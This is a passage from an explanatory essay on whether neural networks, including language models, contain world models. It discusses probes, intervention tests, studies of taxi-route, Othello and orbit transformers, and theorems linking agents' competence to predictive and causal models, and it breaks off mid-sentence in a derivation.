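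Claude's line-breaking is a better example of a useful curve. To decide whether the next word fits, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for different counts follow a twisting curve that needs six dimensions rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. When they replaced the activations in those six dimensions with the averages for another count, the model changed its decision about whether to start a new line.

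The curve helps because of how attention compares two quantities. An attention head multiplies linear functions of two vectors and adds up the results. If the model stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as single numbers, the comparison would give a multiple of $ik$, which keeps growing as the count grows and doesn't single out the end of the line. If it stores them as angles on a circle, the comparison gives

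$$\cos i\cos k + \sin i\sin k = \cos(i-k),$$

which is largest when the two match. By rotating one of the circles slightly, a head can make the peak come a few characters before the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the model's more complicated curves. Near the end of the network, the model arranges the space remaining and the length of the next word so that a flat boundary roughly separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The calculation goes through curves, but the decision is close to linear.

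### Why expect linearity at all?

The usual argument is that later layers start by taking weighted sums, so a network has a reason to put information where weighted sums can reach it. In Llama, each MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and SiLU is a fixed smooth function, $\text{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. The activations $h$ enter only through the linear maps $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$.

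This is a good reason to expect the *ingredients* of a calculation to be linearly decodable, but not every fact that follows from them. Ignoring the rescaling before each layer, two neurons are enough to compute the product that the stairwell probe lacked:

$$\text{SiLU}(a)\,b - \text{SiLU}(-a)\,b = ab.$$

A network that stores the states of the two switches can therefore compute whether the light is on in one layer when needed, without storing the answer beforehand. Something like the onion code is much harder to use, because the network has to decode the tokens one at a time.

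Zhang, Chen and Chen (*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, 2025) give a theoretical reason to expect simple encodings. They assume that $d$ hidden variables, each −1 or +1, generate the data, and ask when a network trained on many tasks will recover those variables instead of a scrambled version of them. A scrambled version with the same information can also solve every task, so success at the tasks doesn't show which one the network has learned.

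Their answer depends on a measure of complexity called degree. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in its largest product. For instance, $3a + b$ has degree 1 and $ab$ has degree 2. Suppose the hidden variables are $a$ and $b$, and one network stores $(a, b)$ while another stores $(a, c)$, where $c = ab$. To output $b$, the second network has to compute $ac$, because $a \cdot ab = b$, so the task has degree 2 for it and degree 1 for the first network. If the task is to output $ab$, the degrees are reversed. If both tasks are equally common, neither encoding is simpler overall. If tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden variables are more common, $(a, b)$ is the simpler encoding.

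Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. With enough tasks and even a slight preference for simple tasks, the encoding with the lowest total degree recovers all the hidden variables, though possibly in a different order or with some signs flipped. They describe this result as a counterpart of the linear representations found in language models, but for two-valued variables. The result also fits Othello-GPT's use of "mine" and "yours".

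However, the theorem makes strong assumptions: the number of tasks grows without limit, some tasks have degree 1, and training finds the encoding with the lowest total degree. Zhang and colleagues also show that an architecture that makes the wrong functions easy to represent can lead to a scrambled encoding. The result makes it more plausible that networks linearly encode simple, widely useful variables, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular language model does, or that these are the variables a researcher would choose to label.

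### Readouts that can find anything

Linear probes can miss things, but using the most powerful readout available creates other problems. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that these problems arise even when researchers use interventions rather than probing alone.

They study a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher transforms the activations with a reversible function $\varphi$, so that one part of the result should hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces that part with its value from another input, reverses the transformation and runs the rest of the network:

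$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h))\big).$$

If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the test counts this as a match. Most studies restrict $\varphi$ to linear functions, but the definition of a match doesn't require that.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any given output, each layer has some activations that produce it. Roughly speaking, $\varphi$ can then identify the input from its activations, and the edit can set activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. $\varphi$ can therefore perform the algorithm's entire computation. Newman's objection to unrestricted structure thus also applies to a test that changes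 what the network does.

The problem also appears with functions that researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues used the task from the Mary and John example, where the model must name the recipient. With a nonlinear $\varphi$, the edits produced the algorithm's answers 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear $\varphi$, the edits' success rate rose during training roughly in line with the model's own ability at the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer $\varphi$ worked almost perfectly throughout training, while one- and two-layer versions did so only later. Training seems to have made simpler functions sufficient, and a researcher who tried only the most powerful $\varphi$ would have missed this.

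A linear readout would miss the onion code, but an unrestricted one would find a board position even in a network that was never trained on a game. Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a principled way to choose how much to restrict the readout.

### Nonlinear but restricted

Researchers can limit a readout without making it linear. For example, they could add products of pairs of activations to a linear probe. This would solve the stairwell example with one extra weight, but a vector of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million such pairs, so the probe could easily overfit. Sutter and colleagues list more general proposals from the literature on probes. Researchers can subtract the score on a control task, as Hewitt and Liang did, or report how accuracy rises with the readout's complexity instead of giving a single score. They can also measure description length, which counts the probe's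 complexity as well as its mistakes, or look for structure without labels.

Researchers can also make held-out tests stricter. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear functions on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the fitting data, the match largely disappeared. This suggests that the functions had not found the model's general method, which should also work for new names. Linear probes can fail such tests too, as those for Llama-2's map did on new continents.

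The most convincing approach is probably to start with a specific hypothesis about the format. The onion readout is nonlinear but has a fixed form, in which each token has one vector whose scale depends on the token's position by a simple formula. When Csordás and colleagues removed this dependence on position, which the hypothesis requires, the success rate of their edits fell to 21%. The readout for a circle is even more restricted, since it only computes two weighted sums and turns them into an angle by a fixed rule. Both readouts can fail, unlike an unrestricted one. But somebody has to think of the right format first, and a network could store its world model in one that nobody has tried.

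## Does a decodable state show that a model can predict how its world unfolds?

A probe's score shows only that the current state of the world can be decoded from a model, not that the model correctly predicts what follows. In some networks that give taxi directions, a linear probe can find the taxi's location over 90% of the time, yet the networks' predictions about where the taxi can go next depend on how it got there. Linear decodability doesn't seem to be necessary for good prediction either, although networks that predict well often have it.

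### States defined by their futures

Computer scientists have a definition of "state" that doesn't refer to anything inside a system. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If $L$ is the set of all legal sequences, the histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent when

$$s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L \quad \text{for every continuation } x.$$

According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, a finite machine can recognise the legal sequences if histories fall into a finite number of such groups. The smallest such machine has exactly one state for each group.

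Suppose a game has two columns that can each hold two discs. Players take turns dropping a disc into the left column (L) or the right one (R), and the only rule is that nobody can add to a full column.

| Moves so far | Discs (left, right) | Legal next moves | Is LL legal next? | Is RR legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | L or R | Yes | Yes |
| L | 1, 0 | L or R | No | Yes |
| LR | 1, 1 | L or R | No | No |
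| RL | 1, 1 | L or R | No | No |
| LL | 2, 0 | R | No | Yes |

LR and RL lead to the same state, because the same moves are possible after both for the rest of the game. The histories "none", L and LR lead to three different states, but all three allow the same next moves, so you have to look two moves ahead to tell them apart.

Suppose a network stores the number of discs in each column as two activations, and the column used first as a third. A linear probe would recover the state perfectly, even on new games. But if later layers also use the third activation, the network's predictions after LR and RL can differ, although the two games have the same possible futures.

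### Looking beyond the next move

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this definition into tests for networks. They count a network as accepting a continuation if it gives each token at least a minimum probability, which was 1% in their main experiments. They prove that if a network accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history, it also accepts exactly the legal longer continuations.

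Being almost perfect on next tokens is much weaker. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, in which play continues until the board is full. Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high and a program always picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the board. Each column has 1,001 possible heights, and only one of them is full, so the share of states with no full column is

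$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

In all those states, every guess is legal.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. In their compression test, they take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations from the network after one, and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. A single disagreement counts as a failure. In their distinction test, they take histories that lead to different states and look for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that are real.

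### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The driving-directions model mentioned earlier is one of the transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained from scratch on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, to imitate traffic, and another from random walks. When the shortest-route network was given new journeys, 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible.

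The state here is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The destination is already in the prompt, so Vafa and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the intersection from the last layer's activations.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
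| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-route network, but the network treated two routes to the same state alike in only 10% of cases. On this compression test, the random-walk network scored 100% when only the next move was considered and 50% when full continuations were.

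Zhong, Liao and colleagues found a similar gap in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), where they trained new networks on the shortest routes. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead, with extra terms to keep its activations consistent, raised probe accuracy from 92.6% to 96.7% but raised compression only from 0.11 to 0.14.

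Some of the low scores in the table are probably unavoidable. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. It would therefore miss many real differences between states and have low distinction recall. The same reasoning doesn't explain the compression scores as easily, because the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

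Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's map was. They took this as evidence that the network's errors weren't just occasional departures from a correct map.

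In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the turn a network chose with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route network's valid journeys from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced them to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust, and still completed 51% of journeys when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Quanta Magazine's description of blocked streets seems to refer to this kind of test, which changed the turns but not the streets.

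### Othello, chess and seating plans

The contrast is even clearer in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random legal games. The two scored about equally well on next-move legality and board probes, but on compression the championship network scored 0.00 and the random-game network 0.98. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with the network's lowest-ranked legal move, the championship network completed 1% of games without an illegal move and the random-game network completed 99%. Random games probably help because they include many positions that good players avoid.

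*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in chess. Networks trained on a range of datasets frequently failed when an adversary chose legal moves meant to make them predict an illegal one. Linear probes for the board had only a limited causal connection with the networks' predictions.

Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that fit the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the answer. But when two lists of clues left the same plans possible, it often gave different answers about whether a further clue could be true, and its compression score was 0.21. The best of the eight models, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored 0.53. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores may not apply to current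 ones.

### A board built from local rules

A network that passes these tests may still work in an unexpected way. As Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, student researchers found in 2024 that Othello-GPT, trained on random games, uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, to work out the board state that probes find. For example, one neuron implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

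The rule makes sense because a disc on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But it is wrong when the move is legal because of a different line and nothing on row 4 changes colour. Other neurons usually correct such mistakes. The students conjectured that Othello-GPT combines many unreliable rules instead of running one short algorithm. The architecture may encourage this, because eight layers are too few to replay a long game one move at a time.

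Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by combining many circles. She thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use, and a collection of rules for an 8×8 board wouldn't carry over to a 10×10 one. She also suspects that such collections make networks brittle in new situations.

That objection is reasonable if a world model has to be compact, but the predictive definition doesn't require that. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on random games almost always treated equivalent histories alike and coped with unusual moves. Within ordinary Othello, the network's rules seem to form a good predictive model.

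Later work on Othello supports the claim that the network represents the board, but doesn't show that it computes this representation in a simple way. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board's layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe what individual neurons do. It also describes Othello-GPT as updating a model of the board and then using it to choose legal moves. Local rules are compatible with a model of the board, because the network can use the rules to keep that model up to date.

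### No map, or an imperfect one?

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas dispute Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that the taxi network trained on random walks has an accurate map and makes mistakes because it sometimes fails to track its position on that map.

They found a direction in the activations for each intersection by averaging over many visits. To test whether the network uses these directions, they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that turn in none of the cases without the edit, and in 8% when the edit used random intersections.

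They also tested whether the activations encode how the streets connect. For each compass direction, they fitted a separate linear probe to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. The probes chose correctly among 4,516 intersections 89.2% of the time, even when the taxi was at an intersection that hadn't been used to fit them. This test is closer to the predictive definition than an ordinary probe is, because it concerns what happens next as well as the current state.

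The errors mostly occur on journeys unlike those in training. The typical destination is nine moves from the start in ordinary random walks, but it was 32 moves away in Vafa and colleagues' map test. Over half of the illegal turns came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the test and 0.1% of ordinary rides. In these situations, the signal for the taxi's true position becomes weaker, and because thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions, the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal at that intersection.

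This could explain why the reconstructed map looked so bad. Vafa and colleagues scattered errors at random in their control, but a network that has lost track of its position can give a series of directions that would be correct from a different location. The algorithm may then draw a false street between the actual position and that location.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined the network's activations during the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes, the activations after both routes gave the correct intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

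The test's strictness makes this decline steeper. For distant destinations, a typical continuation was about 80 moves long, so 30 of them contain about 2,400 tokens. If disagreements were independent and affected only one token in 3,500, the network would still fail half the time, since

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{3500}\right)^{2400} \approx 0.50.$$

Their defence is convincing for the random-walk network but incomplete, since strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69. It also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes. In a new network of this kind, their readout reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections, and the street probes were right 23.5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the location much more often, perhaps because they used a different fitting method and sample of routes.

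The random-walk network seems to have an imperfect predictive model, which works well on rides like those in its training data and poorly on long rides that are still far from their destination. The shortest-route networks seem to have much less of one. In either case, a correct readout at one intersection doesn't guarantee that the network will keep track of the taxi for the next 80 moves.

Changes to training can also make predictions more coherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network trained on the same random walks to predict its own next activations as well as the next token. Writing out intermediate steps may help too. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compared which neurons were active after different histories, and reports that transformers writing out their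 steps had recovered the underlying automaton.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have a predictive model to achieve a wide enough range of goals.

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two options: push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times, or do the same and have it open more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one option. If $k$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a capable robot chooses that. If $k$ is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. The researcher can therefore infer from where the robot switches that the door opens about 70% of the time.

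Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe the current one, and that every state is reachable from every other. The probabilities also have to stay fixed, and the agent's choices can't be random. For every goal made up of at most $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition, the researcher can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

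$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.07 if $n$ is 101 and 0.02 if $n$ is 1,001. Agents that pursue longer goals therefore need more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes needn't contain any information about these probabilities.

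The assumptions are strong, but the result doesn't seem to depend on all of them. In an experiment with 20 states, agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

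The theorem doesn't directly cover a language model that only predicts text, because such a model doesn't choose actions to achieve assigned goals. It also doesn't imply that the agent uses its model to plan, or that a linear probe could find the model. The information about the door must be somewhere in the robot, but it could be spread across the robot's weights. While the robot is deciding, its activations might contain only "choose more than 6". A researcher couldn't fit an ordinary probe for this one door, because the door's probability is the same for every input.

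Richens and colleagues point out that their method has the opposite weakness. If an agent had an accurate model but planned badly, its choices would reveal little of what it had learned, though a probe might still find it.

### Beliefs about hidden states

When part of the world is hidden, a good predictor has to keep track of which states are likely. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers. One of its examples is a process that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, read by someone who starts at an unknown point.

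| Digits so far | What comes next in the cycle | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If the next digit is 0, the one after is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Certainly the random digit | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | Either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 1 |

Both histories give the same prediction for the next digit, but they lead to different beliefs, and the difference matters one digit later. A network trained only to predict the next digit therefore still has a reason to keep them apart. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities for the hidden states, the ideal belief after a new token $x$ is

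$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of outputting $x$ while moving between each pair of hidden states. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. The ideal beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the last layer's 64 activations reproduced this fractal. The map worked about as well when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, the map's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't a product of the fitting.

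In another process, many of the 36 possible beliefs gave the same next-token prediction. A linear probe could decode these beliefs from the activations of all the layers together but not from any single layer, so probing one layer at a time would have missed most of their structure. Distances between beliefs in the activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

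Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformers use the beliefs. The processes also had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, a complete belief would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the process with 36 beliefs perfectly, though its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require linearly decodable states. Training often seems to produce such states, but the small recurrent networks with "onion" codes show that it doesn't always.

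## Does a decodable quantity show that a model has captured causes?

Decodability alone doesn't show that a model has captured causes. A causal world model correctly predicts what would happen if something changed, whereas a probe only reads off how things are. In the best-studied case, planetary motion, a transformer learned to predict orbits almost perfectly, but when researchers retrained it to output gravitational forces, its answers followed nonsensical laws. Other researchers then changed the inputs and the training, and could decode the force with an R² of 0.999, but they didn't test whether the new networks use it to calculate orbits.

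### One set of records, three explanations

Suppose a market trader records for 100 days whether a musician plays in the square and whether the square is crowded.

| | Crowded | Not crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Musician plays | 40 days | 10 days |
| No musician | 10 days | 40 days |

These records are enough for good predictions, since the square is crowded on 80% of the days with music. But music may draw the crowds, crowds may draw the musician, or good weather may bring out both. All three explanations fit the records equally well, but they imply different results if the town intervened.

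| Explanation | Crowded days if the town pays the musician to play daily | Days with music if a festival fills the square daily |
|---|---|---|
| Music draws crowds | 80% | 50% |
| Crowds draw the musician | 50% | 80% |
| Weather brings out both | 50% | 50% |

Researchers write such a change as $\text{do}(x)$. To calculate its effects, they drop the changed variable's usual dependence on its causes and keep all the others:

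$$P(v \mid \text{do}(x)) = \prod_{i \,\notin\, x} P(v_i \mid \text{causes of } v_i).$$

The chance of a crowd is 80% if music draws crowds, but it stays at 50% if crowds draw the musician, because in that case the crowd doesn't depend on the music.

A network trained on these records could have one direction for music and another for crowds, and linear probes could decode both perfectly whichever explanation was true. A researcher also couldn't fit a probe for the explanation itself, because it is the same for every input, like the probability that the robot's door opens.

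### Agents that cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Suppose the trader should bring extra stock whenever the chance of a crowd is above one half. Each morning, with probability $p$, the town pays the musician to play, and otherwise it closes the square. The trader knows $p$ but not the outcome. If music draws crowds, the chance of a crowd is $0.8p$, so a good trader brings extra stock when $p$ is above 0.625. Under the other two explanations the chance is $0.5p$, which is never above one half. A researcher who sees only the trader's choices can therefore work out whether music draws crowds, and how strongly, because dividing 0.5 by the trader's threshold of 0.625 gives 0.8.

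The general theorem covers changes that fix, shift or flip any variable without regard to the others, and random mixtures of such changes. It applies to almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment but doesn't affect it. If an agent chooses optimally after every such change, we can work out from its choices the causes and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff, including things it never observes. If its choices fall short of the optimum by a small amount $\delta$, the errors in the recovered model are at most proportional to $\delta$, though weak causal links may be missing. The theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents with long-term goals recovers the probabilities of what follows each action, while this one also recovers which variables cause which.

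Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem starts from an agent that already copes with the changes. It doesn't guarantee that any kind of training produces such an agent, so it doesn't imply that a language model trained on a fixed body of text has a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. For example, more days of the trader's records would never help. Text may well identify many causal relations because, unlike those records, it includes reports of experiments and of what happened after people changed things. But a model can predict more text of the same kind without having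 to cope with changes to the world the text describes.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. It doesn't cover decisions that affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to them, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case. As with the theorem about long-term goals, a probe might not find the model in the agent's activations.

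Richens and Everitt suggest that Othello-GPT's board representation works much like a causal model, because the network responds correctly when researchers edit that representation. This comparison seems too generous, since the network only had to respond to a board that the researchers had already changed.

### A transformer for orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

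A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from guessing that the planet hadn't moved.

They then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further, to output the force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

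$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. When Vafa and colleagues supplied the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network's predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different laws. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance doesn't appear at all. As a check, they predicted forces from the most similar true states in the same training data, and symbolic regression then found Newton's law all five times.

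A small test of three language models from 2025 also gave mostly poor results. The models received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, but the prompt didn't mention that these values were forces.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues' main method, the inductive bias probe, retrains the network, unlike a linear probe. Any system that learns from a few examples has to extrapolate to new cases, and how it does so reveals its assumptions, or inductive bias. If a network has learned a certain world model, it should extrapolate in ways that fit that model.

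The researcher picks a world model that assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$, and makes up many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state. After fine-tuning a separate copy of the network on each dataset $D$, the researcher compares the copies' predictions $\hat{m}_D$ for other inputs. When there are finitely many states and two possible labels, there are two measures:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

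$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Suppose a walker moves along a line of five squares. "Right" and "right, right, left" lead to the same square, so every copy should give them the same label. R-IB measures how often the copies do this, and D-IB measures how often they distinguish sequences that end on different squares. A network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB but fail on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On this task, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal moves scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB.

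The orbit experiment used a continuous version with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The copies often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

In Othello, the state is the board. A transformer whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. It was worse at distinguishing boards that had the same legal moves (0.46) than boards that didn't (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves. The researchers suggest that the networks extrapolate from the set of legal moves more than from the board itself.

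Linear probes recover almost every square in Othello-GPT, but Vafa and colleagues argue that several different states may be decodable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe can't distinguish which of them the network uses. Ordinary probes also depend on the choice of labels, as the "black" and "mine" labels showed, while the measures Vafa and colleagues use depend only on whether two inputs share a state.

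The Othello scores are hard to interpret because the labels were random. Two boards that differed by one disc were as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that uses the contents of each square will probably give similar boards the same label, which lowers its D-IB. An untrained transformer scored higher than the pretrained one, with 0.71 and 0.84. But the pretrained transformer was better at reporting which colour had more discs, with 95.6% accuracy against 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores generally did better on such tasks, but this comparison shows that a low score doesn't rule out a useful representation of the board.

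### Did fine-tuning remove the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit network had encoded the force and that fine-tuning damaged this encoding. They repeated the experiment with the network frozen and used a linear probe to predict the force. On systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

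They also found that the neurons that changed most during fine-tuning became less informative about the planet's speed and distance. The sun's mass was the same throughout the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulation of exploding stars, where every network predicted poorly, a linear probe's estimates of energy had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values, while full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The fine-tuned network had presumably learned about energy from the new labels.

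The original network may have contained the information even though its fine-tuned version failed, but Internò and colleagues' probe doesn't show that the network used it. Their orbital baselines also don't include an untrained network, and even an untrained network could have made the force easier to decode than it is from the raw inputs. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether a network draws on Newton's mechanics when it learns a new task. If fine-tuning destroys the relevant features, the network doesn't draw on them, at least when it is fine-tuned that way.

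### Two steps or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens' vectors start out random, so neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered each coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, because the force depends on distance, which depends on position.

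That conclusion seems too strong. The score of 0.86 is for the token vectors before any layer has processed them. The network predicts positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must distinguish them much more precisely.

Still, the redesign worked well. In a simplified dataset with a single planet, Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the predictions much more stable. Finally, they varied the context, the number of past positions the network receives. Applying Newton's laws requires only two, because the current and previous positions together determine how the planet is moving.

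The table shows the best linear probe scores from any layer. The ellipse's parameters are its two semi-axes, $a$ and $b$, and a vector $\vec{A}$ that points from the sun to the planet's closest approach.

| Context | Force, R² | Ellipse parameters, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network has a Newtonian world model and the long-context network has a Keplerian one. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, so they also argue that good prediction isn't enough for a world model.

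### The same information in two formats

The planet's position $\vec{r}$ and velocity $\vec{v}$ determine both the force and the ellipse. In Liu and colleagues' units, for a planet of mass 1,

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{\vec{r}}{r^3}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{2/r - v^2}, \qquad \vec{A} = \left(v^2 - \frac{1}{r}\right)\vec{r} - (\vec{r}\cdot\vec{v})\,\vec{v},$$

and $b = a\sqrt{1-|\vec{A}|^2}$. Take a planet at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2). The force is (−1, 0), $a$ is about 1.79, $\vec{A}$ is (0.44, 0) and $b$ is about 1.60. Someone who knows the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel can also work backwards to the position and velocity.

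The two networks may therefore hold the same information in different formats. A weighted sum recovers the quantities that score 0.999 and 0.998 almost exactly, and the other quantities, which score about 0.9, are also fairly close to linear. This difference in format is what one would expect if one network worked with forces and the other with ellipses, but it could have other causes.

One is that accurate prediction makes the force partly decodable by itself. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

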